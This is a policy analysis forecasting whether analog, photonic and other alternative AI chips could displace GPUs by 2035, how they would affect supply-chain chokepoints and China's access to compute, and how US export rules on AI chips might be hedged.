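The ratios shouldn't be multiplied if one observation led to another. A cloud company would probably run its own benchmark before ordering, so a good benchmark followed by a repeat order might justify a ratio of 10, but not 24.

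The benchmark has to cover the whole system, including the signal conversions that reduce a photonic processor's performance, as *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025) also points out.

Repeat orders are better evidence than a first installation, because a customer may buy one system as an experiment. The *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), a regular list of AI accelerators, records that Intel delivered the GPUs for Aurora, a large American supercomputer, then cancelled the product line.

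The survey also helps in finding cancellations, because it gives a reason for each chip it removes. Two of the companies it reports as winding down, Untether AI and Esperanto, made digital chips. Their closures show how hard it is to compete with Nvidia, but are little evidence of whether analog or optical computing works.

### How other forecasts compare

Published forecasts each cover a single hardware family and use different measures, so none is a direct equivalent. The closest is Barnett's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will photonic tensor cores be ubiquitous in machine learning by 2030?* A photonic tensor core is an optical circuit for multiplying matrices. With 95 forecasters, the median answer was 13% and the mean was 16.6%. With 96, Metaculus still showed 13%, along with a range of 5% to 21% that presumably contained half of the forecasts. Another Metaculus listing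 shows 7% and is probably later, since it has 97 forecasters.

Even 7% is far above the table's 0.3% for photonic chips supplying a tenth of inference capacity by 2030, although "ubiquitous" sounds like a harder test. The lower figure seems better supported, because no company has a photonic processor in large-scale production and only four years remain, but the Metaculus forecasters may know something that the calculation leaves out.

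GESDA's five-year forecast for photonics is even more optimistic. Its expert panel also expects neuromorphic computing to dominate AI for robots in ten years and become the technological basis of AI in 25. One of the topic's chairs, Johannes Schemmel, heads the Heidelberg group that develops BrainScaleS, so the earlier warning about close involvement applies here too.

Market analysts expect slower growth. Yole Group's *Market and Technology Trends* forecasts custom optical systems in 2027, general-purpose ones in 2028 and early adopters from 2029. Mounier's *The race for high performance computing* reports Yole's estimate of nearly a million optical processors in 2034, in a market worth $2.7 billion. That is 1.4% of Nvidia's current annual sales to the largest cloud companies. Even if spending on GPUs stopped growing, optical chips would need to do about eight times as much computing per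 dollar as GPUs to supply a tenth of capacity.

Yole expects the number of optical processors to double each year from 2027. If total AI capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the optical share would shrink unless each new generation of optical chips was also much faster. Yole's forecast therefore fits niche survival better than partial displacement.

Other market figures depend on unclear categories. Stratistics MRC values the photonic AI processor market at $1.7 billion in 2026, a year before Yole expects the first shipments, so the two firms are probably counting different products. For neuromorphic chips, Digital Engineering 24/7 reports a Jon Peddie Research estimate of $87 million to $340 million for 2025, so even the estimate for a past year spans a fourfold range. Jon Peddie Research expects a market of up to $4.1 billion by the early 2030s, but it describes the chips as a new segment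 in small devices, not a replacement for GPUs.

### Scoring the forecast

The forecaster should write down the definitions, data source and scoring date now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a good starting point. It converts each chip to an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing peak 8-bit operations per second, then multiplies by the number of chips sold.

The database has three limits for this purpose:

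- It covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so a scorer would have to add any challenger from another company.
- Most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. A challenger with an estimated 10% share might really have 7% or 15%. A fair rule is to go by the central estimate and mark such cases as disputed.
- It uses peak ratings, which would flatter chips like EnCharge's that spend most of their time waiting for memory. Where independent measurements exist, the scorer should use those.

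Sales data also don't separate training from inference, since most accelerators can do both. Whoever scores the forecast will need a second source, such as cloud companies' reports of how they use their chips.

The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 8% scores 0.0064 if no challenger reaches a tenth and 0.85 if one does. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 or 0.98. If no challenger reaches a tenth, the two scores differ by less than 0.01, so this one question can't show who forecasts better. Yearly questions about benchmarks, orders and shipments would give more evidence, and much sooner than 2035.

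Vague terms can make scoring unreliable. A believer could call photonic AI "mainstream" once a few cloud companies offered it, while a sceptic could wait until it outsold GPUs. Press releases can also mislead scorers. Lightmatter calls itself "the leader in photonic (super)computing" in its announcement for a 2026 industry summit, but the products it describes there are optical connections for switches and accelerators (Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server*). A scorer who relied on the company's description of itself would record progress in optical computing when the evidence points to absorption.

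The calculation could also be too pessimistic. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* multiplies the chances of many separate conditions, and a long enough chain makes almost any outcome look impossible. People who use this method often forget that the later steps are easier if the early ones succeed. In this forecast too, if an analog chip clearly beat GPUs in 2028, money and factory space would follow, so the timing share should rise along with the likelihood ratio.

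## Which supply-chain chokepoints would survive a change of hardware

If AI moved to analog or photonic chips, export controls on lithography would be much less effective, because these chips are easier to print than GPUs. Controls on memory, packaging and design software would mostly survive, since most of the new chips still need digital processors and large memories beside them. There is roughly a 2% chance that a change of hardware lets China escape the controls by 2035. Licensed sales, Chinese factories and better algorithms are already weakening them.

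### What each kind of hardware needs

The best-known chokepoints are ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines and the few leading-edge fabs that use them. Three others also matter:

- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** is a stack of memory chips that sits right next to the processor and feeds it data. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it.
- **Advanced packaging** joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one. TSMC does most of this work for AI accelerators.
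- **Design software** turns a description of a circuit into a layout that a factory can print, and simulates how the circuit will behave. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Germany's Siemens dominate the market.

The table covers hardware for large language models. Its entries are judgements, and those on memory, packaging and refrigeration rely on well-known public facts.

| Family | EUV machines | Leading-edge fabs | HBM | Advanced packaging | Design software | New dependencies |
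|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog | Avoids, except perhaps for digital partner chips | Same | Needs | Usually needs | Needs | Special memory materials in some designs |
| Photonic | Avoids, except perhaps for digital partner chips | Same | Needs | Needs | Needs, with optical tools added | Lasers, indium phosphide, lithium niobate |
| Superconducting | Avoids | Avoids, but needs a niobium line | Needs this or a new cold memory | Needs a version that works when cold | Needs specialised tools | Helium refrigerators |
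| Neuromorphic (digital) | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Needs | Depends on the design | Needs | None |
| Thermodynamic | Avoids in prototypes | Avoids in prototypes | Probably needs | Unclear | Needs | None yet |

Analog chips gain little from the smallest transistors. TetraMem's latest design, for example, uses a 12-nanometre process, which doesn't require EUV. A country stuck with older factories might even benefit more from analog hardware than its rivals would. In the model by Chen and colleagues, one block of a language model used 398 millijoules to read a prompt on a digital chip and 104 on a mostly analog one. Suppose an older factory doubles the energy of the digital parts and leaves the analog part unchanged:

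- all digital: 2 × 398 = 796 millijoules
- mostly analog: 49 + (2 × 55) = 159 millijoules

The analog advantage grows from 3.8-fold to fivefold.

The memory chokepoint is harder to avoid, because an analog accelerator for large models will probably need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), as a GPU does. A model with a trillion weights would fill about 15,600 of TetraMem's planned chips, whereas three of Nvidia's B200s have enough HBM to hold the same weights at 4 bits each.

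Photonic systems combine old and new manufacturing processes. *Controlling Light*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events up to 2023, reports that Lightmatter made its optical parts with a 90-nanometre process but supported them with 12-nanometre electronics. Tsinghua University's ACCEL chip reportedly came from a 180-nanometre line at SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, but it performs a narrow task. A photonic processor for language models needs its electronics and memory close to the optical chip, so packaging could matter more than it does for GPUs.

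Superconducting chips avoid more of today's chokepoints than the other alternatives do. But without dense memory that works at low temperatures, a large system would still need conventional memory outside the refrigerator. Neuromorphic chips vary more in which chokepoints they avoid. Intel made Loihi 2 with a process that uses EUV, while BrainChip's first Akida chip was made on a 28-nanometre line, which does not need EUV.

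### New chokepoints

Silicon emits light very poorly, so photonic systems need lasers made of other materials, usually indium phosphide. Demand for these lasers is already rising because data centres use them for optical links. Semiconductor Today's *IQE first-half 2026 revenue up 43% year-on-year* reports that IQE, a Welsh maker of semiconductor wafers, planned to convert existing equipment to produce more indium phosphide in the second half of the year. Its photonics revenue had grown 45%, to £38.5 million, partly because of military contracts.

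China refines most of the world's indium and has required export licences for indium phosphide since February 2025, so the United States wouldn't necessarily control this chokepoint.

Thin-film lithium niobate raises the same problem. A voltage changes how the material bends light, which makes it useful for fast modulators, and Q.ANT builds its processors from it. One of the main commercial suppliers of the thin-film wafers, NanoLN, is in Jinan, China. A Western photonic company that avoids relying on Taiwan for its optical chips could come to depend on China for its materials.

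Large superconducting computers would need the kind of helium refrigerators that particle accelerators use. Few companies build them, and the best known, Linde and Air Liquide, are European. The refrigerators are large, expensive and sold in small numbers, so governments could restrict them more easily than lasers.

### What Chinese officials and companies have said

Chinese advocates of photonics have argued for years that it offers a way round the lithography controls. In 2020 Yichen Shen, who runs Lightelligence, said photonic chips didn't depend much on the manufacturing process, so electronic chips from a 28-nanometre line could match the effect of 7-nanometre ones. The president of Sintone, a Beijing company, reportedly said China could make photonic chips without EUV machines.

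In March 2023 Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, said photonics could help China "to change lanes and overtake", and she expected a production line that year. Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, predicted that photonic chips would eventually make electronic ones obsolete. CSIS collected these statements but could not find out what had happened to the production line, which Sintone was reportedly building.

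CSIS thought Yao's prediction was unlikely to come true soon, because photonic processors can do only a few kinds of calculation and have to work with electronic chips. But it saw "at least a partial path" to leading-edge performance without the most advanced equipment, and warned against assuming that the controls would permanently limit Chinese chipmaking.

That reading is fair, though some of the performance figures behind it were weak. Lightelligence advertised its PACE processor as 25 to 100 times as fast as an Nvidia GPU in certain applications, and claimed an advantage for another product without publishing the measurements. The system Lightmatter later published was less than half as efficient as a B200.

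Official support has continued, with Shanghai Jiao Tong University opening a photonic computing laboratory in June 2026. Its director, Zou Weiwen, called the technology "an important pathway for achieving breakthroughs in computing power", but said researchers still had to overcome fundamental scientific challenges to reach its theoretical performance (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab*).

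Government plans from the same year mention several of the alternatives:

- The national informatisation plan calls for breakthroughs in in-memory computing, the stacking of chips and the integration of optics with electronics, according to Yicai's *国家信息化“十五五”规划* (2026). It also calls for better manufacturing of advanced conventional chips.
- The plan for Zhangjiang, Shanghai's high-technology zone, names optical and brain-like chips, as TMTPost's *上海张江高新技术产业开发区发展“十五五”规划* (2026) reports.

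These plans show that China is backing alternatives alongside ordinary silicon. They don't reveal how much money each technology will get.

### What China actually produces

The best-documented photonic production line belongs to CHIPX, a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The line, completed in June 2025, can process 12,000 six-inch wafers of thin-film lithium niobate a year. *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, a comment from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, says the line has more capacity than similar European ones but calls it a research line. Older machinery is good enough to make these chips, and China has plenty of it.

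A rough calculation shows how far this is from supplying AI on a national scale. Suppose each wafer provides enough optical chips for ten processors, and each processor matches Lightmatter's 65.5 trillion operations per second. A year's output would be:

12,000 × 10 × 65.5 trillion ≈ 7.9 million trillion operations per second

That equals the rated 16-bit speed of about 3,500 B200s. Ten times as many processors per wafer would raise the total to only about 35,000. Lightmatter's optical chips use silicon rather than lithium niobate, and the line also serves other purposes, so the true figure could differ a lot. But China would need many such lines, along with the matching electronics.

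Lightelligence's accounts provide the best evidence on sales. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes the company as the university's partner in the new Shanghai laboratory. Lightelligence's shares rose about 380% on their first day of trading in Hong Kong in April 2026. The company claims to be the first to deploy hybrid optical-electronic computing at large scale.

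Lightelligence earned 19.1 million yuan (a little under $3 million) from optical computing in the first half of 2026, according to Securities Times's *曦智科技上市后首份财报* (2026). Nvidia sells that much to the largest cloud companies about every seven minutes. Lightelligence's computing revenue had quadrupled in a year, but even if it kept quadrupling annually, it would take almost six years to reach a tenth of Nvidia's current sales to those customers.

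Lightelligence earned three times as much from optical links as from computing. According to *WAIC 2026* (Li, 2026), the company now argues that moving data between GPUs is a bigger problem than making faster chips. Its next processor, PACE 3, pairs an optical chip with an electronic one, and the company expects such hardware to work alongside GPUs. This is a more modest aim than making 28-nanometre electronics match 7-nanometre chips.

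Optical links could still help China sooner than photonic processors could. The Securities Times reports that Lightelligence has deployed optical switching in a cluster with several thousand accelerators. A country that can't make the fastest chips can use better links to combine more of the slower ones. Photonics would then weaken export controls by becoming part of digital systems, without replacing any digital chips.

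Prinano, a company in Hangzhou, says it can make optical chips without even the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines. Its nanoimprint process presses a pattern into a coating with a mould instead of projecting it with light. According to *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026), Prinano claims to have made eight-inch wafers this way and to have cut costs by 90%. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) reports a debate about the volumes and yields the process can achieve and its value for other kinds of chip. A photonic processor would still need an electronic chip made in a conventional factory.

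### The chance that every step succeeds

A challenger undermines the controls only if it succeeds, factories can make it without the controlled suppliers, and a restricted country can produce it in large numbers. With illustrative values of 10%, 50% and 50%, the chance is:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.5%

Each 50% is conditional on the earlier steps, so the manufacturing figure is the chance that a successful challenger avoids the controlled suppliers. The chance for an average prototype may differ.

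Replacing the 10% with the earlier forecast of 8% for AI inference by the end of 2035 gives 2%. The corresponding figures are 0.25% for the end of 2030 and about 0.6% for training by 2035.

The need for HBM and digital partner chips suggests that the chance of avoiding the controlled suppliers is below 50%. The chance of large-scale production may be higher than that, since China already has about half the world's capacity for making chips with older processes, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

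The controls affect all three probabilities. They give China a reason to fund alternatives, to choose designs it can make domestically, and to build the factories before the designs are profitable. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will invest wherever the controls are weak or absent, and gives neuromorphic computing as an example.

| Assumption | A challenger succeeds | It avoids controlled suppliers | China scales it | Result |
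|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Controls redirect Chinese investment | 12% | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| The winning design needs HBM or a leading-edge partner chip | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |

Modest changes in the same direction double the risk. But pressure from the controls doesn't guarantee results. Japan's government funded Josephson computers throughout the 1980s, but silicon improved too fast for them to compete. CSIS also acknowledges that China could concentrate its money on the wrong technologies.

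The calculation leaves out a challenger that succeeds only in China. A Chinese buyer would compare a photonic chip with the GPUs it can get, not with Nvidia's best, so a chip that fails elsewhere might sell there. CSIS projected 4.6 million AI accelerators in China and 14.3 million in the United States by the end of 2025. If new capacity followed the same split, a challenger with a tenth of the Chinese market would have 2.4% of the two countries' total. To reach a tenth of that total from China alone, it would need about 41% of the Chinese market.

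A 3% chance of success in China alone, given that no challenger succeeds worldwide, would add 2.7 percentage points (0.90 × 0.03) to the illustrative 2.5%. But the effect would be smaller, because a tenth of China's capacity is a limited amount of extra computing.

### Threats that are closer

Licensed sales have supplied much of China's computing power. Of the 4.6 million accelerators in CSIS's estimate, about 2.7 million are chips that Nvidia modified to comply with American rules. The estimate relied on projected deliveries, and regulations were changing, so the true number may be lower. According to CSIS's study of Chinese localisation, the Trump administration has since approved exports of Nvidia's second-most powerful AI chip.

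Smuggling is harder to measure, so the estimate of 4.6 million excludes it. It may also involve manufacturing equipment. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Asia Times, American officials suspect that one of ASML's EUV machines may have reached China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick questioned the company's executives about it in meetings that began in April 2026.

Chinese fabs already make AI chips without EUV. They use multipatterning, which divides a fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another with DUV machines. This lowers the share of working chips and makes production slower and more expensive, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) explains. But *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) concludes that China's several hundred DUV machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026, which Huawei will package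 into accelerators. The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic products will make up half of China's AI chip market that year.

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, finds that foreign toolmakers have kept selling China large quantities of very capable equipment despite the EUV ban. China may also develop EUV itself. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025) mentions a reported prototype based on older ASML machines. It is a long way from a machine that can run in a factory every day, but success would weaken the lithography chokepoint for ordinary digital chips too.

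**Algorithmic progress** reduces the computing power a developer needs. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figures and that many recent gains came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much.

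If chips achieve 40% of their rated 16-bit speed during training, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 Nvidia H100s for 100 days. Finishing in the same time would take about 200,000 H20s, a much slower chip that Nvidia designed for China. That is roughly a tenth of the H20s and similar chips in CSIS's estimate. China therefore probably has enough hardware for such a run, if its developers can match Anthropic's methods.

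The disclosure weakens one of CSIS's main arguments, that Chinese developers will fall behind once a single frontier model requires millions of chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the most capable ones may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that newer methods would reduce this to about 10²⁶.

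Besides the chips they use for training, developers also need many more to run experiments and serve customers. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research. A country with few chips might train a strong model but be unable to run it for many people.

| Way the controls weaken | Position in late 2026 | Evidence of scale | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
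| Licensed sales | Under way | About 2.7 million modified chips projected by the end of 2025 | Future sales only |
| Smuggling | Under way | No reliable count | Partly |
| Chinese fabs | Under way | Millions of high-end dies expected in 2026 | Partly |
| Algorithmic progress | Under way | Most 2026 Claude models under 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Alternative hardware | Early products | Under $3 million of optical computing sales at Lightelligence in half a year | Difficult once factories know how to make it |

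For the next few years, the first four matter far more than alternative hardware, and they also reduce China's need for it. A company that can buy Nvidia's chips, or good ones from Huawei, has less reason to rewrite its software for a photonic processor, so tighter controls on ordinary chips could make the alternatives more attractive.

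## What export rules cover, and how to hedge them

The main US export rule on AI chips named analog, photonic and spiking designs in 2022, but since October 2023 it has referred to chips with "digital processing units". A purely analog or photonic accelerator therefore probably falls outside the rule, however fast it is. The government could close this gap with little effort, but broad early controls on the new technologies would probably do more harm than good.

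### The October 2022 text

The United States lists controlled goods under Export Control Classification Numbers. The number for advanced AI chips is 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, created in October 2022. The entry covered a chip that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting working memory such as DRAM, and that also scored at least 4,800. The score depended on the kind of circuit:

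- digital: trillions of operations per second × bits per operation
- analog: trillions of operations per second × 8
- both on one chip: the sum of the two

The bureau's examples of computing units included memristors, photonics, analog memory, spiking units and spintronics, which uses the magnetism of electrons. The list didn't name superconducting logic, but the ordinary formula applied to it because it is digital. Thermodynamic chips were the only family of today's challengers that the text didn't clearly cover.

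Under the rule, a unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output from N inputs, and each adjustable weight counted as an input. Read literally, this gave an analog column with 512 inputs and 512 weights 2,047 operations per output, about twice the 1,024 that chipmakers would normally count. Exporters also had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so a start-up that exaggerated its chip's speed in a brochure could have brought the chip under export control.

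### The October 2023 revision

Companies complained that the calculation was unclear and that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed and introduced total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, and the bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. The top tier of the revised entry covers chips with "one or more digital processing units" and either a TPP of at least 4,800 or both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A second tier covers some less powerful data-centre chips.

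Performance density is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic dies (separate pieces of silicon) with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. Factories generally use these transistors at 16 nanometres and below. The bureau added the density test to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a few restricted ones.

This revision removed the analog formula. The bureau's explanation of the new entry discusses simpler calculations and the need to cover more chips useful for AI training, but doesn't mention analog units. The bureau may have dropped them by accident while simplifying the calculations. The revision also removed the 600-gigabyte condition, even though the bureau told one commenter it was keeping that condition.

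### One analog chip under both texts

Suppose an analog chip performs 600 trillion operations per second. Under the 2022 text it would score exactly 4,800, so the rule would cover it if it also met the data-transfer condition. Under the later text, whether the chip is covered depends on what else is on it and how the exporter reads three phrases.

The threshold applies to chips "having one or more digital processing units having" the required TPP. That could mean that the digital units alone must reach it. But the definition of TPP adds up "all processing units on the integrated circuit", which suggests that the analog part also counts if the chip has any digital unit, as most real designs do.

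An analog voltage also has no bit length, so the 2022 text assumed 8 bits. An exporter might now use the resolution of the converters that feed the analog array, and a chip with 4-bit converters would then score half what it would have under the 8-bit assumption.

The table adds a small digital processor that performs 20 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
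| 2022 text, analog part only | 600 × 8 = 4,800 | Covered, if data transfer is fast enough |
| Later text, no digital unit | None | Outside 3A090 |
| Later text, digital unit only | 20 × 8 = 160 | Outside 3A090 |
| Later text, all units, 8-bit converters | (600 + 20) × 8 = 4,960 | Covered |
| Later text, all units, 4-bit converters | (600 × 4) + (20 × 8) = 2,560 | Depends on density |

In the last case, if the whole chip were made in an older factory with planar transistors, none of its area would count and the density formula would divide by zero. If the digital processor were on a separate 50-square-millimetre die with non-planar transistors, the density would be 2,560/50, or about 51, far above the limit. A hybrid can look extremely dense because the analog die adds to its performance but not to its counted area.

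The entry still lists "in-memory processors" among its examples, but that doesn't settle whether it covers analog in-memory chips. Some in-memory processors are digital, and a chip of a listed type must still meet the thresholds. A company can ask the bureau to classify its chip, but a published clarification would help everyone else.

This affects few products so far. Lightmatter's photonic package performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 1,050 even if every operation counts. EnCharge AI's card would reach 1,600 if its rating is for 8-bit operations, but the rule exempts chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

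### Older entries that still apply

A chip outside 3A090 isn't necessarily free to export. The Bureau of Industry and Security kept several older entries that cover parts of the alternative hardware:

- **Neural network chips** have an entry with no performance threshold. Read literally, it could cover almost any AI chip, so its practical reach depends on how officials interpret it.
- **Optical chips** for signal processing are covered if they contain a laser, a light detector and waveguides. A photonic processor that takes its light from a separate laser chip might fall outside.
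- **Optical computers** have their own entry, but their logic elements must consist of "directly coupled optical devices". Most current designs return to electronics between steps, so they may not qualify.
- **Superconducting digital circuits** are covered if a gate's delay multiplied by its power is below 10⁻¹⁴ joules. The Japanese multichip computer used about 0.3 microwatts per junction. With ten junctions and a delay of 10 picoseconds per gate, that gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, well within the controlled range.
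- **Fast converters** are covered when the same chip also stores or processes the digitised data. For a resolution of 8 or 9 bits, the limit is 1.3 billion samples per second. A photonic processor could exceed this. Analog in-memory chips often use many slower converters side by side, and the rule doesn't add their speeds together unless they take turns sampling the same signal.

These entries are a patchy substitute for 3A090. They focus on components and methods, so a slow optical chip may need a licence while a much faster analog one doesn't. The newest data-centre restrictions also depend on 3A090 and related entries, so a chip covered only by an older entry may not be subject to them.

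### Changes up to late 2026

The later amendments added new ways to enforce the rule but don't appear to have restored the analog formula. The entry still contained the term "digital processing units" when the Bureau of Industry and Security republished it in February 2025, in a correction to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

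That rule makes chip factories and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip until they have evidence otherwise. The presumption applies to chips made at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, or with non-planar transistors. An approved or authorised designer can overcome it by stating the chip's TPP and performance density. The factory or an approved packaging company can also overcome it by confirming that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

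TetraMem's 12-nanometre analog design would probably start under this presumption. The company would have to decide whether analog operations count before it could supply a TPP figure. The chip should easily pass the transistor test, however, because it has only 64 million weights. Chips from older planar lines, which suit many analog and photonic designs, avoid the presumption.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China. Under certain conditions, it now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. Its default had been to refuse these applications.

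The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The bureau mentions no change to the definition of a covered chip in its summary.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new licence requirement begins when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, provides these customers with more than 12 million TPP. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit is roughly 333 B200s. But the requirement covers only chips under 3A090 and related entries, so a data centre of purely analog accelerators could provide the same amount of computing without reaching the limit.

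### Five ways to hedge

**A technology-neutral performance measure** would fix the most obvious gap. The bureau could replace "digital processing units" with "processing units of any kind" and count analog operations at 8 bits or at the converters' resolution, whichever is higher. The bureau should also state that a hybrid chip's score includes every unit on it.

Simply restoring the 2022 formula would bring back its faults. Tsinghua University's ACCEL chip performs only a narrow task, with a largely fixed optical pattern, but its reported speed of 4,600 trillion operations per second would give it a score of 36,800, slightly above the B200's. A better formula would count only operations whose weights the user can change. For chips near the threshold, the bureau could also require a speed test on a standard language model.

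The January 2026 policy already uses memory bandwidth, which is a helpful second measure for chips that generate text. But a bandwidth threshold would miss an analog chip that holds the whole model in its own arrays.

Officials could use **a watch list** to tell when alternative hardware starts to matter. The list can include the forecast's indicators, such as independent benchmarks and repeat orders from cloud companies, plus Chinese production figures. A few analysts could maintain it from company accounts, customs data and technical papers. Someone outside the companies and laboratories involved should judge whether a result counts.

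**Review triggers** would commit the government to act on the analysts' findings. One confirmed indicator could start a 90-day technical review, and two unrelated ones could require the bureau to publish a draft rule. If a developer trained a frontier model mainly on alternative hardware, the bureau could put the prepared rule into force immediately. The triggers should lapse after three years unless officials renew them, so that the list doesn't become outdated while still in use.

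Preparing the draft early would ease a conflict that arose in 2022. Companies said the first chip rule had caused confusion and asked for more notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. With an early draft, companies could comment years before the rule was needed, and the final rule could then take effect quickly.

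**Data-centre reporting** could apply regardless of which chips an operator uses. Operators above a certain size would report who their large customers are, what hardware those customers rent and how much electricity it uses. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the 333 B200s at the current limit would draw about half a megawatt. Analog chips ten times as efficient would do the same work with 50 kilowatts, so operators should also report a measure of output, such as tokens processed. Reporting on chips outside the export rules might need a new law.

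**Controls on new inputs** would restrict the special materials and equipment that alternative hardware needs, such as indium phosphide lasers or large helium refrigerators. Of the five hedges, only this one could directly slow production inside China, but it is also the most expensive because most of these inputs have other uses.

| Hedge | Main cost | Main benefit | What it misses | Effect on research |
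|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral performance measure | Testing and more classification requests | Brings fast analog and photonic chips under the sales rules | Chips that China makes itself | Small if prototypes and published work stay exempt |
| Watch list | A few analysts | Earlier warning | Secret programmes | Almost none |
| Review triggers and draft rule | Staff time and false alarms | A faster, better-tested response | Developments that nobody chose to track | Small, though a draft may deter some partnerships |
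| Data-centre reporting | Paperwork and loss of confidentiality | Works for any kind of chip | Data centres inside China | Small if university clusters are exempt |
| Controls on new inputs | Lost sales, retaliation and dearer optical links | Slows foreign production | Inputs that China already makes | Large, because laboratories use the same materials |

### When a hedge is worth its cost

A hedge is worth buying if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

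chance it is needed × loss without it × share of the loss it prevents > cost

The chance that a hedge will be needed depends on the hedge. A neutral performance measure matters if any challenger succeeds, because its chips could then be sold to China. The middle forecast for a challenger succeeding by the end of 2035 is 8%. Input controls matter if China can mass-produce the hardware without the suppliers that the United States and its allies control, and the chance of that is about 2%.

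The table assumes that losing control over AI hardware in this way would cost $100 billion. That figure, the costs and the shares are illustrative round numbers, and the costs cover the whole period to 2035.

| Hedge | Chance needed | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Expected benefit | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch list, triggers and draft rule | 8% | $20 million | 2% | $160 million | 1% |
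| Neutral performance measure | 8% | $100 million | 5% | $400 million | 2% |
| Data-centre reporting | 8% | $500 million | 5% | $400 million | 10% |
| Controls on new inputs | 2% | $9 billion | 50% | $1 billion | 18% |

The first two hedges are worth their cost even though they will probably never be needed. Data-centre reporting is not quite worth its cost if alternative hardware is the only reason for it. But it would also help officials detect smuggled GPUs and disguised customers, so its full benefit could easily exceed $500 million. Adding the hedges' benefits together would overstate the total, because several of them would prevent part of the same loss.

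The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the loss were $1 trillion, even the input controls would barely be worth buying, with a break-even chance of 1.8%. If it were $10 billion, none of the four would be. People who agree about photonic chips may therefore still disagree about early controls, because they disagree about how dangerous it would be for China to have more computing power.

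The calculation also assumes that a hedge doesn't change the chance of the event it guards against. Early controls might raise that chance by giving China a stronger reason to develop its own supply. Without input controls, the expected loss is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion. If the controls halved the loss but doubled the chance to 4%, the expected loss would still be $2 billion, on top of the controls' $9 billion cost.

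### The arguments over early controls

The best argument for acting early is that know-how is hard to take back. Once engineers in another country can build a working production line, restricting the equipment achieves much less. Controls on finished chips also cost companies least before a large market develops, when they have few sales to lose and no Chinese customers. That low cost supports adding analog and photonic accelerators to the performance rule now. It is a weaker argument for input controls, because the lasers and modulators already have a large market in optical links.

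Open research would suffer most from broad controls. In comments on the 2022 rules, one respondent warned that restrictions on Americans' support for Chinese chipmaking would have a "chilling effect" on work with Chinese universities and on the recruitment of Chinese students. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that these restrictions do not cover published information or fundamental research. It had also exempted technology shared with foreign nationals inside the United States from the new licence requirement for advanced chips. Any rule for alternative hardware should keep both exemptions.

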